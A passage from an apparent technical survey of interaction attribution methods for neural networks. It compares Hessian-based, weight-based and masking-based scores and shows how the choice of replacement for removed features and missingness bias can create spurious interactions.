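so it covers the two ends of the context scale and nothing between them. Squaring removes the sign. ArchDetect then merges pairs that share a feature into larger groups. The merging relies on a true statement, that a non-additive effect among many features implies one in every pair of them, but the converse is false. The function x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ has three interacting pairs and no three-way effect, and merging would still join all three features. Averaging has its own blind spot: in a three-way XOR, a pair's mixed differences have opposite signs in the two contexts and can cancel.

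Tsang and colleagues justify leaving out the middle contexts by assuming that mixtures of real and replaced values do not create interactions among more than three features, on the grounds that a blank token is meaningless. This assumption rules out much of the removal-artefact reading without testing it. One of their synthetic functions contains a term that switches on only when 20 features all have their baseline values. ArchDetect finds the interacting pairs in this function perfectly, and the paper counts that as a success, but in a real network a reaction to 20 simultaneous blanks would be a removal artefact.

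Their stability test is more informative than they suggest. They ranked pairs using only the intact context, then added the fully masked context and checked how many of the top-ranked pairs stayed at the top. For BERT and the image classifier ResNet152, the overlap was very low. Apparently, different pairs interact most when the rest of the input is masked than when it is intact. Either reading could explain this difference, but a score that combines the two contexts hides it.

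### Derivatives at the input

Another approach makes tiny changes to the input instead of masking features. Dividing a mixed difference by the product of its two step sizes and shrinking the steps towards zero gives the second derivative ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j. The Hessian is the matrix of these derivatives for all pairs of features. It requires no replacement values, and every feature other than i and j keeps its actual value, so the Hessian seems ideal when people disagree about what removing a feature does.

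The Hessian is zero at almost every input for many networks. The ReLU activation function outputs its input when that is positive and 0 otherwise. A network built from ReLUs and weighted sums is made of flat pieces joined at kinks, so its second derivatives are zero everywhere except at the kinks, where they do not exist. For example, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) behaves like an AND. With both features at 1 and zeros as replacements, the mixed difference is 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. The Hessian at this point is 0 because the interaction comes entirely from a kink some distance away.

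Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with SoftPlus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, without retraining. The replacement makes the derivatives usable, but they now depend on β, a parameter that sets how sharply the curve bends. In the AND example, the second derivative at the input is 0.20 with β = 1 and 0.0005 with β = 10, and neither value is correct for the original network.

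Smooth networks can have the same problem. Janizek and colleagues trained a network on XOR, where the output is high if exactly one of two features is on. The trained network is flat around all four possible inputs, so the Hessian is zero at each, even though the effect of each feature depends entirely on the other.

### Derivatives along a path

Integrated Hessians, the method that Janizek and colleagues propose, collects second derivatives between a baseline and the input. It builds on Integrated Gradients, which scores a feature by adding up its first derivatives along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x. The score of feature i is itself a function of the input, so the method can score how much feature j contributes to it. For two different features the result is

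Γ_ij = (x_i − x′_i)(x_j − x′_j) ∫∫ αβ · ∂²f(x′ + αβ(x − x′))/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ,

with α and β each running from 0 to 1. (This β has nothing to do with SoftPlus.) On the XOR network, with both features on and a baseline of zeros, the method correctly finds a strong negative interaction.

Unlike the plain Hessian, this formula depends on a baseline. For f = x₁ · x₂ at (1, 1), the second derivative is 1 everywhere. With a baseline of (0, 0), Γ₁₂ is 1/4. With (1, 0), the factor x₁ − x′₁ is zero, so the score is zero, as the mixed difference was. Janizek and colleagues offer a variant, Expected Hessians, that averages over many baselines from the training data, so the result depends less on any one of them.

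Some points on the path count more than others. The product αβ is the fraction u of the way from the baseline to the input, and the second derivative at that point has a weight proportional to −u ln u. This weight is zero at the input itself and peaks about 37% of the way along, and 60% of the total weight falls in the half nearer the baseline. For a photograph with a black baseline, most of the weight therefore goes to dark copies of the picture, with less than half the original pixel values. These copies aren't patchworks like masked images, but they still differ from ordinary photographs.

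The scores also measure something different from dividends. For x₁ · x₂ with a zero baseline, the pair's dividend is 1 and the single-feature dividends are 0. Integrated Hessians gives 1/4 to each of Γ₁₁, Γ₁₂, Γ₂₁ and Γ₂₂, so it attributes half of a pure interaction to single features.

Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025), in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, extend the method to three or more features by applying Integrated Gradients repeatedly. They fitted a Gaussian process, a smooth statistical model, to 500 samples from a formula with two three-way products, and the third-order scores recovered the structure they expected. But for a product of k features with a zero baseline, the k^k scores of order k are all equal, and only k! of them involve k different features. The share of the effect that appears as a k-way interaction therefore falls from 50% for two features to 22% for three and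 under 4% for five. A small high-order score from this method does not mean the network makes little use of high-order combinations.

### Reading the weights

Neural Interaction Detection (Tsang, Cheng and Liu, 2017, *Detecting Statistical Interactions from Neural Network Weights*) computes interaction scores from a network's weights, without masks or derivatives. It uses the fact that features can interact only if their paths through the network meet at a hidden unit. For each unit in the first hidden layer, the method takes the smallest absolute weight connecting the unit to the features in a set. It multiplies this weight by the unit's influence on the output, computed by multiplying the absolute weights of all later layers. A pair's interaction strength is the sum of these products over all first-layer units.

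In tests on ten synthetic functions, the method ranked a truly interacting pair above a non-interacting one 92% of the time on average, compared with 87% for the best earlier method. Some errors came from single-feature effects that the network had modelled with shared units, which made them look like interactions. Adding a small separate network for each feature raised the figure from 85% to over 99% on one function, but lowered it from 98% to 70% on another because the separate networks absorbed part of a real three-way interaction.

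Absolute values cause a more basic problem, because they hide cancellation. Suppose one hidden unit computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂), another computes ReLU(−x₁ − x₂), and the output is the first minus the second. The output is exactly x₁ + x₂, which has no interaction, but the method gives an interaction strength of 2. Janizek and colleagues point out more generally that two networks can compute the same function and receive different scores. The method also works only for plain feed-forward networks, which rules out most current language and image models.

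For letter recognition, the weight-based method reported an interaction among all 16 input features without masking any inputs. This is only weak independent support for high-order interactions, because the ranking deliberately favours large sets over their subsets and the score is not a Harsanyi dividend. The score comes only from the weights, so it is the same for every input and cannot show how the network combines features in a particular case.

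### Two methods from 2026

*H-Sets* (Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues, 2026) uses the Hessian to group pixels in photographs. A segmentation model first divides each photograph into regions. In each selected region, the method starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score and adds pixels whose second derivative with it exceeds a threshold. It then repeats the search from the added pixels, up to 2,000 or 3,000 pixels per set, and stops after five sets. To make ReLU networks differentiable, it uses a smooth curve other than SoftPlus, which Mehrotra and colleagues found produced noisy patterns. Only positive derivatives can pass the threshold, so redundant pixels, whose interaction is negative, do not qualify.

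The scoring step is less convincing. H-Sets samples subsets of the pixels, measures how steeply the output changes in the direction of each subset along a path from a baseline, and adds up the absolute values. The paper describes this sum as an estimate of the Harsanyi dividend, but it lacks the alternating signs that make additive effects cancel in the dividend. As a result, a group of pixels with purely additive effects also gets a positive score.

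H-Sets had the highest faithfulness score in all eight comparisons, which covered four networks and two datasets, with 1,000 correctly classified images per test. The faithfulness test replaces the highest-scoring pixels with noisy estimates from their surroundings and measures how far accuracy drops, so the evidence for H-Sets depends on removal even though the method itself uses derivatives. With the VGG network on ImageNet photographs, H-Sets scored 0.34, against 0.32 for the next best method and 0.13 for Integrated Gradients.

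It is also unclear how much the Hessian contributes. In one test, the faithfulness score stayed between 0.37 and 0.41 as the Hessian threshold changed from 0.1 to 0.8. Starting from random pixels instead of those with high Integrated Gradients scores had a larger effect, for example lowering the faithfulness score from 0.65 to 0.50 for VGG on bird photographs. The results show that H-Sets finds important regions, but much of its success may come from the single-pixel scores it starts with.

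*Aumann-SHAP* (Belahcen and Mussard, 2026) addresses how to divide a known dividend among its features. The method compares two inputs, such as a rejected loan applicant and a changed version who would be accepted. The Shapley value splits each dividend equally among its features. Aumann-SHAP instead cuts each feature's change between the two inputs into small steps, computes the interaction at every combination of steps, treats each step as a separate player, and sums the Shapley values of each feature's steps.

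For x₁ · x₂² with both features going from 0 to 1, the dividend is 1, and the equal split gives each feature ½. With finer steps, the new split approaches ⅓ for x₁ and ⅔ for x₂. On real data the difference is usually modest. The order of the features by importance changed for 17 of 138 credit applicants. In a test that turned an image of a 1 into a 7 pixel by pixel, the new split scored 0.8928 and the equal split 0.8916. In a heart disease example, cholesterol's share of a three-way dividend was +0.0034 under the equal split and −0.0044 under the new one. Belahcen and Mussard call the equal split a sign error with serious medical consequences. That seems too strong, because the total dividend is only 0.0103 and no correct split is known for this case.

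Aumann-SHAP changes how credit for a dividend is divided among features, but not the size of the dividend. If the dividend is an artefact of hybrid inputs, such as one patient's cholesterol combined with another's heart rate, the method divides the artefact more finely without removing it.

### When masking and derivatives agree

For smooth functions, an exact formula connects the two approaches. If features i and j are single numbers and all other features keep their actual values, the mixed difference is

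Δ_{ij} v(N \ {i, j}) = ∫∫ ∂²f/∂x_i∂x_j dx_i dx_j,

where the integrals run from the replacement values to the actual values. Masking adds up the second derivative over a whole rectangle, while the Hessian gives its value at one corner, the intact input.

If the derivative at the intact input and the interaction score have the same sign, the interaction is already present for tiny changes to the real input, where no mask is involved. This is good evidence that the replacement did not create the interaction. It is little evidence of the interaction's size, since the rest of the rectangle may contain a strong reaction to the mask that happens to have the same sign. The derivative also cannot confirm what happens in other contexts, and the four averaging indices put nearly all their weight on contexts where many other features are missing.

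Disagreement between the Hessian and the masked interaction is harder to interpret. In the XOR network, the Hessian is zero and the masked interaction is large, and the masked interaction describes the rule the network learned. But a network that reacts abnormally to grey squares could produce the same pattern. The Hessian cannot be used to distinguish these cases, because the relevant behaviour lies outside the small neighbourhood it describes.

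Agreement with Integrated Hessians covers larger changes to the input, but it is a less independent check because both methods usually share a baseline. A black baseline image that misleads the network can affect its outputs both on the masked copies and near the dark end of the path. Janizek and colleagues found that Integrated Hessians identified important interactions about as well as the Shapley interaction and Shapley–Taylor indices, but their test used ten independent, normally distributed features and simple functions of pairs. Because the features were independent, unlike pixels in a photograph or words in a sentence, combining values from different examples still gave plausible inputs, so removing features was unlikely to create artefacts.

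## What stands in for a removed feature

Interaction scores come from v(S), which depends on what replaces the removed features. The choice of replacement can reverse the sign of an interaction or make a model that only adds up its features appear to contain interactions of every order.

### Four kinds of replacement

Let x be the input, S the set of kept features, R the set of removed ones, and f the network's output score. Researchers mostly use one of four replacements:

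- Fixed values: v(S) = f(x_S, b_R). Each removed feature takes a set value b, such as zero, the average pixel or a mask token.
- Sampling from the overall distribution: v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_R)]. The removed features take values drawn from the data without regard to the kept ones, and v(S) is the average output. Other names for this are marginal and interventional sampling.
- Conditional sampling: v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]. The removed features take only values that occur together with the kept ones. Another name is observational sampling.
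- Resampling from other inputs: v(S) = (1/K) Σ f(x_S, x_R^(k)). The removed features take the values they have in K other inputs, the donors.

Resampling usually estimates the average over the overall distribution, but researchers can also choose donors to suit a question. In *Attributing to Interactions with GCPD and GWPD*, MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris give the example of a network that recognises French. Replacing one word of a French sentence with a word from an English sentence hardly changes the output, while replacing all of them changes it a lot, so the words are redundant. If the donors were other French sentences, even replacing every word would change little.

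A fixed value is the easiest replacement for a removed feature, but the choice of value can be arbitrary. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that an all-zeros baseline can give counterintuitive scores because zero may have no particular meaning in the data.

Two features that are always equal show how much the choice of replacement matters. Both are 0 in half the data and 1 in the other half. The function is f = x₁ · x₂ and the input is (1, 1).

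| Replacement | Neither kept | Only x₁ kept | Only x₂ kept | Both kept | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Fixed at the average, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Overall distribution, one donor for both | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 |
| Overall distribution, a separate donor for each | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | +0.25 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

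When a single donor replaces both inputs to the AND function, it supplies two equal values, so the average score with neither feature kept is 0.5. Using a separate donor for each feature breaks the link between them and lowers that average to 0.25. With conditional sampling, keeping x₁ = 1 means that x₂ must also be 1, and vice versa. Either feature alone then gives the full score, so the two features appear redundant.

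MacLeod and colleagues use another definition of the interaction, which also subtracts the amount expected from the correlation between the features. For a product, their score is (x₁ − μ₁)(x₂ − μ₂) − cov(x₁, x₂), where μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages of x₁ and x₂. In this example, the score is 0.25 − 0.25 = 0.

Some of these differences disappear in special cases. In *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2024) prove that conditional and overall sampling agree when the features are independent, and that overall sampling agrees with fixed values set to the averages when the function is linear. Neither condition holds for neural networks applied to text or photographs, because the words or patches depend on each other and the networks are nonlinear.

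### True to the model or true to the data

The main dispute is over whether to use overall or conditional sampling. The 2017 paper behind SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, proposed conditional sampling but used overall sampling as an easier approximation. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) argues that conditional sampling was the wrong goal and that overall sampling is correct in its own right.

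One argument for drawing removed features from their overall distribution is causal. The numbers fed into an algorithm cause its output, regardless of what causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, a researcher should set it by hand and leave the others as they would have been. Setting x₁ by hand does not change x₂, so x₂ should keep its overall distribution when it is the removed feature.

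Their example uses the same two features as the table, with the function f = x₁. This function ignores x₂, but at (1, 1) conditional sampling gives x₂ a Shapley value of 1/4 and gives the pair an interaction of 1 − 1 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.5, the same as for x₁ · x₂. Conditional sampling cannot distinguish the two functions because they agree on (0, 0) and (1, 1), the only inputs in the data. The other replacements give f = x₁ an interaction of zero.

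Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, and the results favoured overall sampling. But they defined the correct score as a feature's coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, which is exactly what overall sampling gives for a linear model. The experiments therefore could not have favoured conditional sampling.

Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, found another problem with conditional sampling. If no other case in the data shares any of the input's exact values, keeping even one feature leaves only the input itself to average over. Every non-empty S then has the score f(x), so all features get equal credit, whatever the model does. This is the same pattern of scores as the full OR, so with ten continuous features, conditional sampling would produce 1,023 dividends of equal size and alternating sign for any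 network whose output at x differs from its average. Averaging over near matches helps, but in their tests on data from 442 diabetes patients, the scores changed with the amount of smoothing.

Sundararajan and Najmi prefer to replace removed features with fixed values, called a baseline. They prove that Shapley values with a fixed baseline are the only attributions that satisfy a list of axioms, including that unused features get no credit. The proof takes the baseline as given, and they suggest choosing it by context. For a rejected loan applicant, the baseline could have the same age as the applicant, so that the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. But a feature whose replacement equals its actual value cannot interact with anything, so this choice also removes every interaction that involves age.

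In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) defend conditional sampling. Mixing values from different inputs produces cases that could never occur, such as handwritten digits with random pixels from other digits, and a network's behaviour on them may be meaningless. They also show that overall sampling can hide bias. They trained a network to predict income from census data, then fine-tuned it to depend less on sex. The new network made the same predictions in 98.5% of cases, but with overall sampling its score for sex fell to zero. With conditional sampling, both networks got similar scores. The zero score reflects that the second network no longer used the sex column, while the similar scores reflect that it still used information about sex from the other columns.

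Their strongest experiment tests explanations of an outlier detector. In normal cases, all 20 features were near 0 or all were near 1. In outliers, the first five features were near the opposite value from the rest. The detector classified every case correctly, so a good explanation should give those five features the highest scores. Overall sampling failed to do so for a quarter of outliers when the data had little noise, and for two thirds when it had more. Conditional sampling made far fewer errors. Overall sampling can combine features near 0 with features near 1, which creates a new outlier that the detector correctly flags, so such inputs are a poor way to represent a removed feature.

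However, another of their results limits what conditional sampling can show about a network. If a network predicts the probability of a label y perfectly, conditional v(S) becomes p(y | x_S), the probability of the label given only the kept features. This probability depends only on the data, so two perfect networks would get identical conditional interactions even if they computed their answers in different ways. Frye and colleagues confirmed the link between v(S) and p(y | x_S) with survey data on drug use, where conditional scores for one model matched scores from 1,024 separate models, each trained on a different subset of ten features.

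Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) conclude in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that the right choice depends on the purpose. They call overall sampling "true to the model" and conditional sampling "true to the data". In one test, hypothetical loan applicants set up to ten of their highest-ranked features to the average. Following the rankings from overall sampling lowered their predicted risk of default much more than following those from conditional sampling. Another test was to find the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated drug response. Rankings from conditional sampling found more of them than rankings from overall sampling, because they shared credit among correlated genes when the model had picked only one.

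Both results make sense, but both tests used linear models and ranked single features, so neither shows which sampling method is better for interactions. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third approach that uses knowledge of how the features cause one another, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice "a source of controversy".

Reading a high-order interaction as conditional dependence is a claim about how the network combines features, so the evidence for it has to reflect the network's behaviour alone. Conditional sampling produces realistic inputs, but the interactions it measures mix that behaviour with correlations in the data.

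### What a fixed replacement cannot do

Fixed values may be unrealistic, but there is one kind of error they cannot cause. **If f is a sum of functions that each depend on at most d features, every dividend of set order above d is zero, whatever the fixed values are.**

The proof uses the fact that the dividend of a sum is the sum of the dividends, so it is enough to check one function g that depends only on the features in a set A, where A has at most d members. Any set S with more than d features contains some feature i that is not in A. The subsets of S form pairs, T and T ∪ {i}, where T does not contain i. The two copies in a pair differ only in feature i, which does not affect g, so their scores are equal. These scores enter the dividend with opposite signs, so every pair cancels and the dividend is zero.

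The proof doesn't depend on the replacement values, so it holds for black squares, mask tokens and even meaningless values. It also holds for sampling from the overall distribution, because the interaction is zero for each donor's fixed values and therefore zero on average. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) proves a related result for several interaction indices. With overall sampling, an index with a high enough maximum order recovers the parts of an additive model exactly, even if the features are strongly correlated. Conditional sampling guarantees this only for independent features.

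The bound also matters for context order: a pair's interaction can differ between contexts only if f contains terms with at least three features.

However, the bound holds only under two conditions. First, a feature's replacement must not depend on which other features are present. Deleting words breaks this condition because the later words change position. Filling a hidden patch with a guess based on the visible patches also breaks it.

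The second condition, that f must also be a sum of small terms on the masked copies, matters more for the removal-artefact reading. A network could add up its features on every natural photograph and still react strongly to three grey squares together. A large dividend above order d proves that the network combines more than d features somewhere, but perhaps only on inputs that contain masks. Using overall sampling, Bordt and von Luxburg found very high-order interactions in a random forest that predicts income. These interactions are real properties of the forest, but some may appear only for combinations of age, job and education that no real person has.

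### Interactions from correlation alone

Conditional sampling breaks the bound even for the simplest additive model. Let f = x₁ + x₂, where both features have a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1) and a correlation of ρ. When x₁ is known, the expected value of the other feature is ρx₁. The four scores are:

- neither kept: 0
- only x₁ kept: x₁ + ρx₁
- only x₂ kept: x₂ + ρx₂
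- both kept: x₁ + x₂

The pair's dividend is (x₁ + x₂) − (1 + ρ)x₁ − (1 + ρ)x₂ + 0 = −ρ(x₁ + x₂). This is a special case of a formula by Fumagalli and colleagues for linear models with normally distributed features. The dividend is zero if removed features are instead replaced with fixed values or sampled from their overall distribution.

If ρ is 0.8 and both features are 1, the dividend is −1.6, although the output is only 2. At (−1, −1) the dividend is +1.6, and at (1, −1) it is zero. The function does the same addition every time, even though the changing dividend might suggest that the network treats each input differently.

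With more features, the same effect extends to the largest sets. Suppose f adds up ten such features, every pair has a correlation of 0.5, and all ten are equal to 1. When s features are kept, each missing one has an expected value of s/(s + 1), so v(S) = s + (10 − s) · s/(s + 1) = 11s/(s + 1). The dividend of a set of k features then has size 11/(k + 1) and is positive for odd k and negative for even k. All 1,023 non-empty sets therefore have non-zero dividends. The dividend of the full set is −1, equal in size to one feature's actual contribution to the sum.

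When a test compares replacements, a genuine interaction should keep its sign. But conditional sampling can change the sign just because the features are correlated, as it did for x₁ · x₂, so such a change is weak evidence of a removal artefact. A sign change between two fixed values needs an explanation other than correlation.

### Searching for the best fixed value

In *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021), Ren, Zhou and colleagues try to find the correct fixed replacement values for a given network. (The first author is not the Ren of the 2023 paper on sparse interactions.) They argue that a good replacement should remove all interactions that involve a feature without creating new ones, so the best replacement gives the explanation with the fewest interactions.

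The paper starts from a function with one interaction, f = w · Π(x_j − δ_j), where the product runs over the features in a set S. The natural replacement for feature j is δ_j, because it makes the product zero. By Theorem 3, if m′ of the replacements are wrong, the single interaction turns into as many as 2^m′ interactions. Theorem 4 gives the number of these that involve k features as C(m′, k − |S| + m′).

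Both theorems follow from rewriting each factor that has a wrong replacement b_j as

x_j − δ_j = (x_j − b_j) + (b_j − δ_j).

The first part is zero when feature j is missing, while the second stays the same. Each of the m′ wrong replacements contributes a factor with two parts, so multiplying out the product gives 2^m′ terms.

In their worked case, f = w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3) at x_p = 3 and x_q = 4. With the replacements 2 and 3, the only dividend is w, for the pair. With 1 and 1, the scores are 2w with neither feature kept, −2w with only p, −w with only q, and w with both. One interaction becomes four:

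| Replacements | Neither | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | w |
| 1 and 1 | 2w | −4w | −3w | 6w |

The four dividends still add up to w, but the pair's interaction is six times as large. The Shapley value of p changes from w/2 to −w, and that of q changes from w/2 to 0.

The new interactions never involve more features than the original one, in line with the degree bound. The wrong replacement values can hide high-order effects. Ren and colleagues consider x₁x₂x₃x₄x₅ with every feature equal to 1. If removed features are set to 0, the whole effect is at order five. If they are set to 0.5, the dividend of each of the 31 non-empty subsets is 1/32, so order five has only about 3% of the total strength.

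One experiment compared replacements on real networks by masking random parts of an image and measuring the interactions in what was left. The ratio R is the total strength of these interactions minus the strength found in white noise, all divided by the strength in the original image. A low R means that masking removed most interactions and added few. The experiment used 20 images each from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs).

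| Replacement | R on MNIST | R on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.17 | 0.66 |
| Average value | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Blurring | 0.42 | 0.73 |
| Conditional sampling | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Learned values | 0.22 | 0.12 |

No standard fixed value did well on both datasets. Zero was the worst choice for digits, and the average was the worst for photographs. The values in the last row were learned by an optimiser. Counting all interactions would take too long, so the optimiser adjusts the replacement values to reduce the effects measured when few other features are present. These effects mostly reflect low-order interactions. As expected, the learned values had the lowest R, because they were chosen to weaken interactions.

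### Is the simplest explanation the right one?

The learned replacements were correct about 98% of the time on 100 artificial functions, and 87% to 92% of the time on the functions from the Neural Interaction Detection paper. But Ren and colleagues themselves decided which replacements were correct, using Occam's razor. They note that 3.2x₁x₂ + 1.5x₃(x₄ − 1) has two interactions as written, but expands to 3.2x₁x₂ + 1.5x₃x₄ − 1.5x₃, which has three effects. They chose the first version because it is simpler. They also left out features whose interactions required conflicting replacements. The high accuracy shows that the optimiser can find the simplest explanation, but not that this explanation is right.

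The simplest explanation may not be unique either. In one of their examples, a feature a appears in two products, (a − 0.5)bc and (a + 0.5)de. Replacing a with 0.5 makes the first product zero and leaves a separate interaction between d and e. Replacing a with −0.5 makes the second product zero and leaves one between b and c, which is an equally simple explanation.

A more basic problem is that a replacement can make an explanation simple by removing nothing. If each feature's replacement is its actual value, all masked copies are identical to the input and every non-empty dividend is zero. Using the same replacements for many inputs makes this harder but does not rule it out. For example, the sky detector scores 1 if any of ten patches is blue. For a photograph in which all ten are blue, grey replacements give 1,023 non-zero dividends. If the replacement for just one patch is blue, every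 masked copy contains some blue and scores 1, so all non-empty dividends are zero. A photograph with no blue patches would have one non-zero, non-empty dividend with these replacements. Across a mixed collection, they would therefore still look much simpler than grey ones, even though a fully masked photograph still contains the blue that the network detects.

An experiment by Ren and colleagues may show this happening. They used adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to fool a network, as the initial replacement values. During optimisation the values moved back towards the original images. The distance fell from 2.33 to 0.43 for one network on MNIST, but only from 1.19 to 1.11 for a network on CIFAR-10. They count this as a success because the optimiser removed the effect of the attack. But replacing part of a digit with nearly the same part of the same digit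 hardly removes it, and the values would also move this way if the optimiser were approaching the trivial solution.

Learned replacements are particularly unsuitable for deciding how important high-order interactions are. The optimiser is designed to weaken low-order effects, so high-order interactions will make up a larger share of what remains. Simplicity is a sensible way to choose between replacements already known to remove a feature's information, but a separate test is needed to show that they remove it, for example on a network whose rule is known in advance.

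## How networks react to the mask itself

To measure missingness bias, the systematic shift in predictions that replacements can cause, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often a network predicts each class on masked and on intact inputs. If q_c is the share of masked inputs that the network assigns to class c, and p_c the share of intact inputs, the bias is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Σ q_c ln(q_c / p_c), summed over all classes.

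Suppose a network classifies 50% of a set of intact brain scans as healthy, but 90% of their masked copies. The bias is then 0.9 ln 1.8 + 0.1 ln 0.2, or about 0.37. The bias would be zero if the two percentages were equal.

This measure is useful but crude. If masking changes as many predictions from "tumour" to "healthy" as from "healthy" to "tumour", the divergence is zero, even though many individual predictions have changed. The divergence can also be positive for an ideal network. If 60% of the scans are healthy and every patch is masked, the best guess is always "healthy", which gives a divergence of ln(1/0.6), about 0.51, even though the network is not reacting abnormally to the mask. The measure is therefore most informative when the masked copies still show enough to identify the class.

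### Black squares and crossword puzzles

The term comes from Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*. They compared two image classifiers on 10,000 ImageNet photographs, removing patches in random order, most salient first, or least salient first. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image and needs a picture without gaps, so they blacked out patches of 16 × 16 pixels. ViT-S is a vision transformer, which converts each patch into a vector called a token, so they dropped the tokens of the removed patches.

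As more patches were blacked out, the ResNet increasingly predicted classes such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. Its predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were masked first. With a quarter of the image masked, its new predictions were largely unrelated to the photograph. The transformer mostly kept its original prediction or switched to a related class. Filling the patches with the average colour or with random colours did not help the ResNet much. Blurring them reduced the bias, but people could still roughly recognise completely blurred photographs, so blurring did not remove all the information.

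This comparison changes both the network and the removal method. When Jain and colleagues blacked out patches for the transformer too, it showed more bias than with dropped tokens but still much less than the ResNet, so much of the advantage seems to come from the transformer itself. But masking can still affect transformers, since the network that missed a visible tumour in the masked brain scan was also a vision transformer.

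The bias also affects explanations. LIME, a common attribution method, fits a linear model to a network's outputs on randomly masked copies of an input. Jain and colleagues ran it with eight mask colours. For the ResNet, the highest-scoring patches under two colours overlapped little more than random selections would. Blacking out these patches also changed the ResNet's predictions about as fast as blacking out random ones did.

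### Removing patches at every layer

*Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) introduces layer masking, a removal method for convolutional networks that needs no retraining. It clears the masked region at every layer and fills a narrow strip along the region's edge with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that the filters don't react to a sharp edge. It also tracks which values depend on visible parts of the image, and later layers use only those.

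The table shows the results for ResNet-50. Each number is the area under the curve of a metric plotted against the share of masked patches. Class entropy measures how evenly the predictions are spread over the classes, so a low value means the network keeps predicting the same few classes.

| Removal method | Accuracy, random patches first | Accuracy, most salient first | Class entropy, random patches first |
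|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.181 | 0.340 | 2.57 |
| Grey | 0.240 | 0.374 | 3.29 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 5.65 |

Replacing random patches with black or grey squares did more damage than replacing the most important ones. Lost information cannot explain this. Balasubramanian and Feizi point out that scattered squares look like a maze or a crossword, while the most important patches tend to form one connected area. With layer masking, removing the most important patches does more damage than removing random ones, as expected.

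The shape of a mask can also reveal the object it covers. A black mask that exactly covers a pair of sunglasses still has the outline of sunglasses. Balasubramanian and Feizi measured this effect by comparing accuracy when a mask covered the object with accuracy when they cut the same mask into four pieces and rearranged them. The results suggested that the network relied on mask shape least under layer masking. Mask colour caused other errors. With black masks, the network often classified prairie grouse as black grouse.

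Whether a replacement is neutral depends on the network's training images, so layer masking is not the best choice for every network. For a ResNet-50 whose training images had included grey patches, accuracy with random removal was 0.723 with grey squares and 0.605 with layer masking. Grey squares also did better for MobileNet and EfficientNet, which had similar training.

Layer masking can also create interactions, which distorts measurements of them, because its last step averages over only the visible positions. Suppose a network averages the evidence from ten patches, of which two contribute 1 and the rest 0. The output is 0.2. If a removed patch counts as 0 and the network still divides by ten, the mixed difference of the two patches is 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 + 0 = 0. If the network divides by the number of visible patches, the changing divisor alone makes the mixed difference 0.2 − 1/9 − 1/9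 + 0, or about −0.02. If only one other patch is visible besides these two, the same effect gives 2/3 − 1/2 − 1/2 + 0 = −1/3.

Dropping tokens can have the same effect, because a transformer's attention weights add up to 1 and so shift to the remaining tokens. A removal method can therefore have little missingness bias and still produce interactions that the intact network does not have.

### How a mask reaction becomes an interaction

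The simplest case is a network that adds up its features but also reacts to the number of masks. If feature i contributes a_i when it is present, and r is the number of masked features, then

v(S) = Σ a_i + h(r), summed over all i in S,

where h(r) is the reaction to the masks. Now take the mixed difference of two features while r other features are masked. The contributions a_i cancel. The copy that keeps both features has r masks, the two copies that keep one have r + 1, and the copy that keeps neither has r + 2. What remains is

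h(r) − 2h(r + 1) + h(r + 2),

the second difference of h. It doesn't depend on which two features the researcher picked, so every pair gets the same interaction.

If h(0) = 0, h(1) = −1 and h(2) = −1.2, every pair of patches scores 0 + 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 in the fullest context, so two patches of empty sky would get the same score as a bird's head and body.

Suppose the pattern continues and each new mask does a fifth as much damage as the one before. With one other feature masked, the interaction of every pair is 0.16, and with two it is 0.032. The interactions are therefore strongest when the input is nearly intact, which suggests that the network depends on global structure. The dividends are also misleading, because with ten features, about 77% of the total that h adds to the dividends belongs to sets of seven to nine features. This network would appear to have high-order interactions under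 both meanings of "order", although it only adds its features together.

The interactions are positive if each new mask does less damage than the last, negative if each does more, and zero if each does the same damage, however much that is. A large missingness bias may therefore leave interactions unchanged, while a much smaller one that levels off quickly affects every pair.

A plot of the average score against the number of masks shows part of this effect. For any network, the second difference of that curve equals the average interaction of all pairs at the corresponding context order, because averaging over all pairs and contexts gives equal weight to every copy with the same number of masks in each of the four terms of the interaction. Redundancy between features can also bend the curve, so a bend does not prove that the network is reacting to masks. Identical interactions among relevant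 and irrelevant features would be stronger evidence, so comparing the two groups is a useful control.

Real networks react to masks less uniformly. Masking scattered squares disrupts a ResNet's predictions more than masking a connected area, so the reaction depends on the masks' positions as well as their number. The artificial interaction therefore differs between pairs of patches, and subtracting the average would not remove it.

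### The trade-off between removal and familiarity

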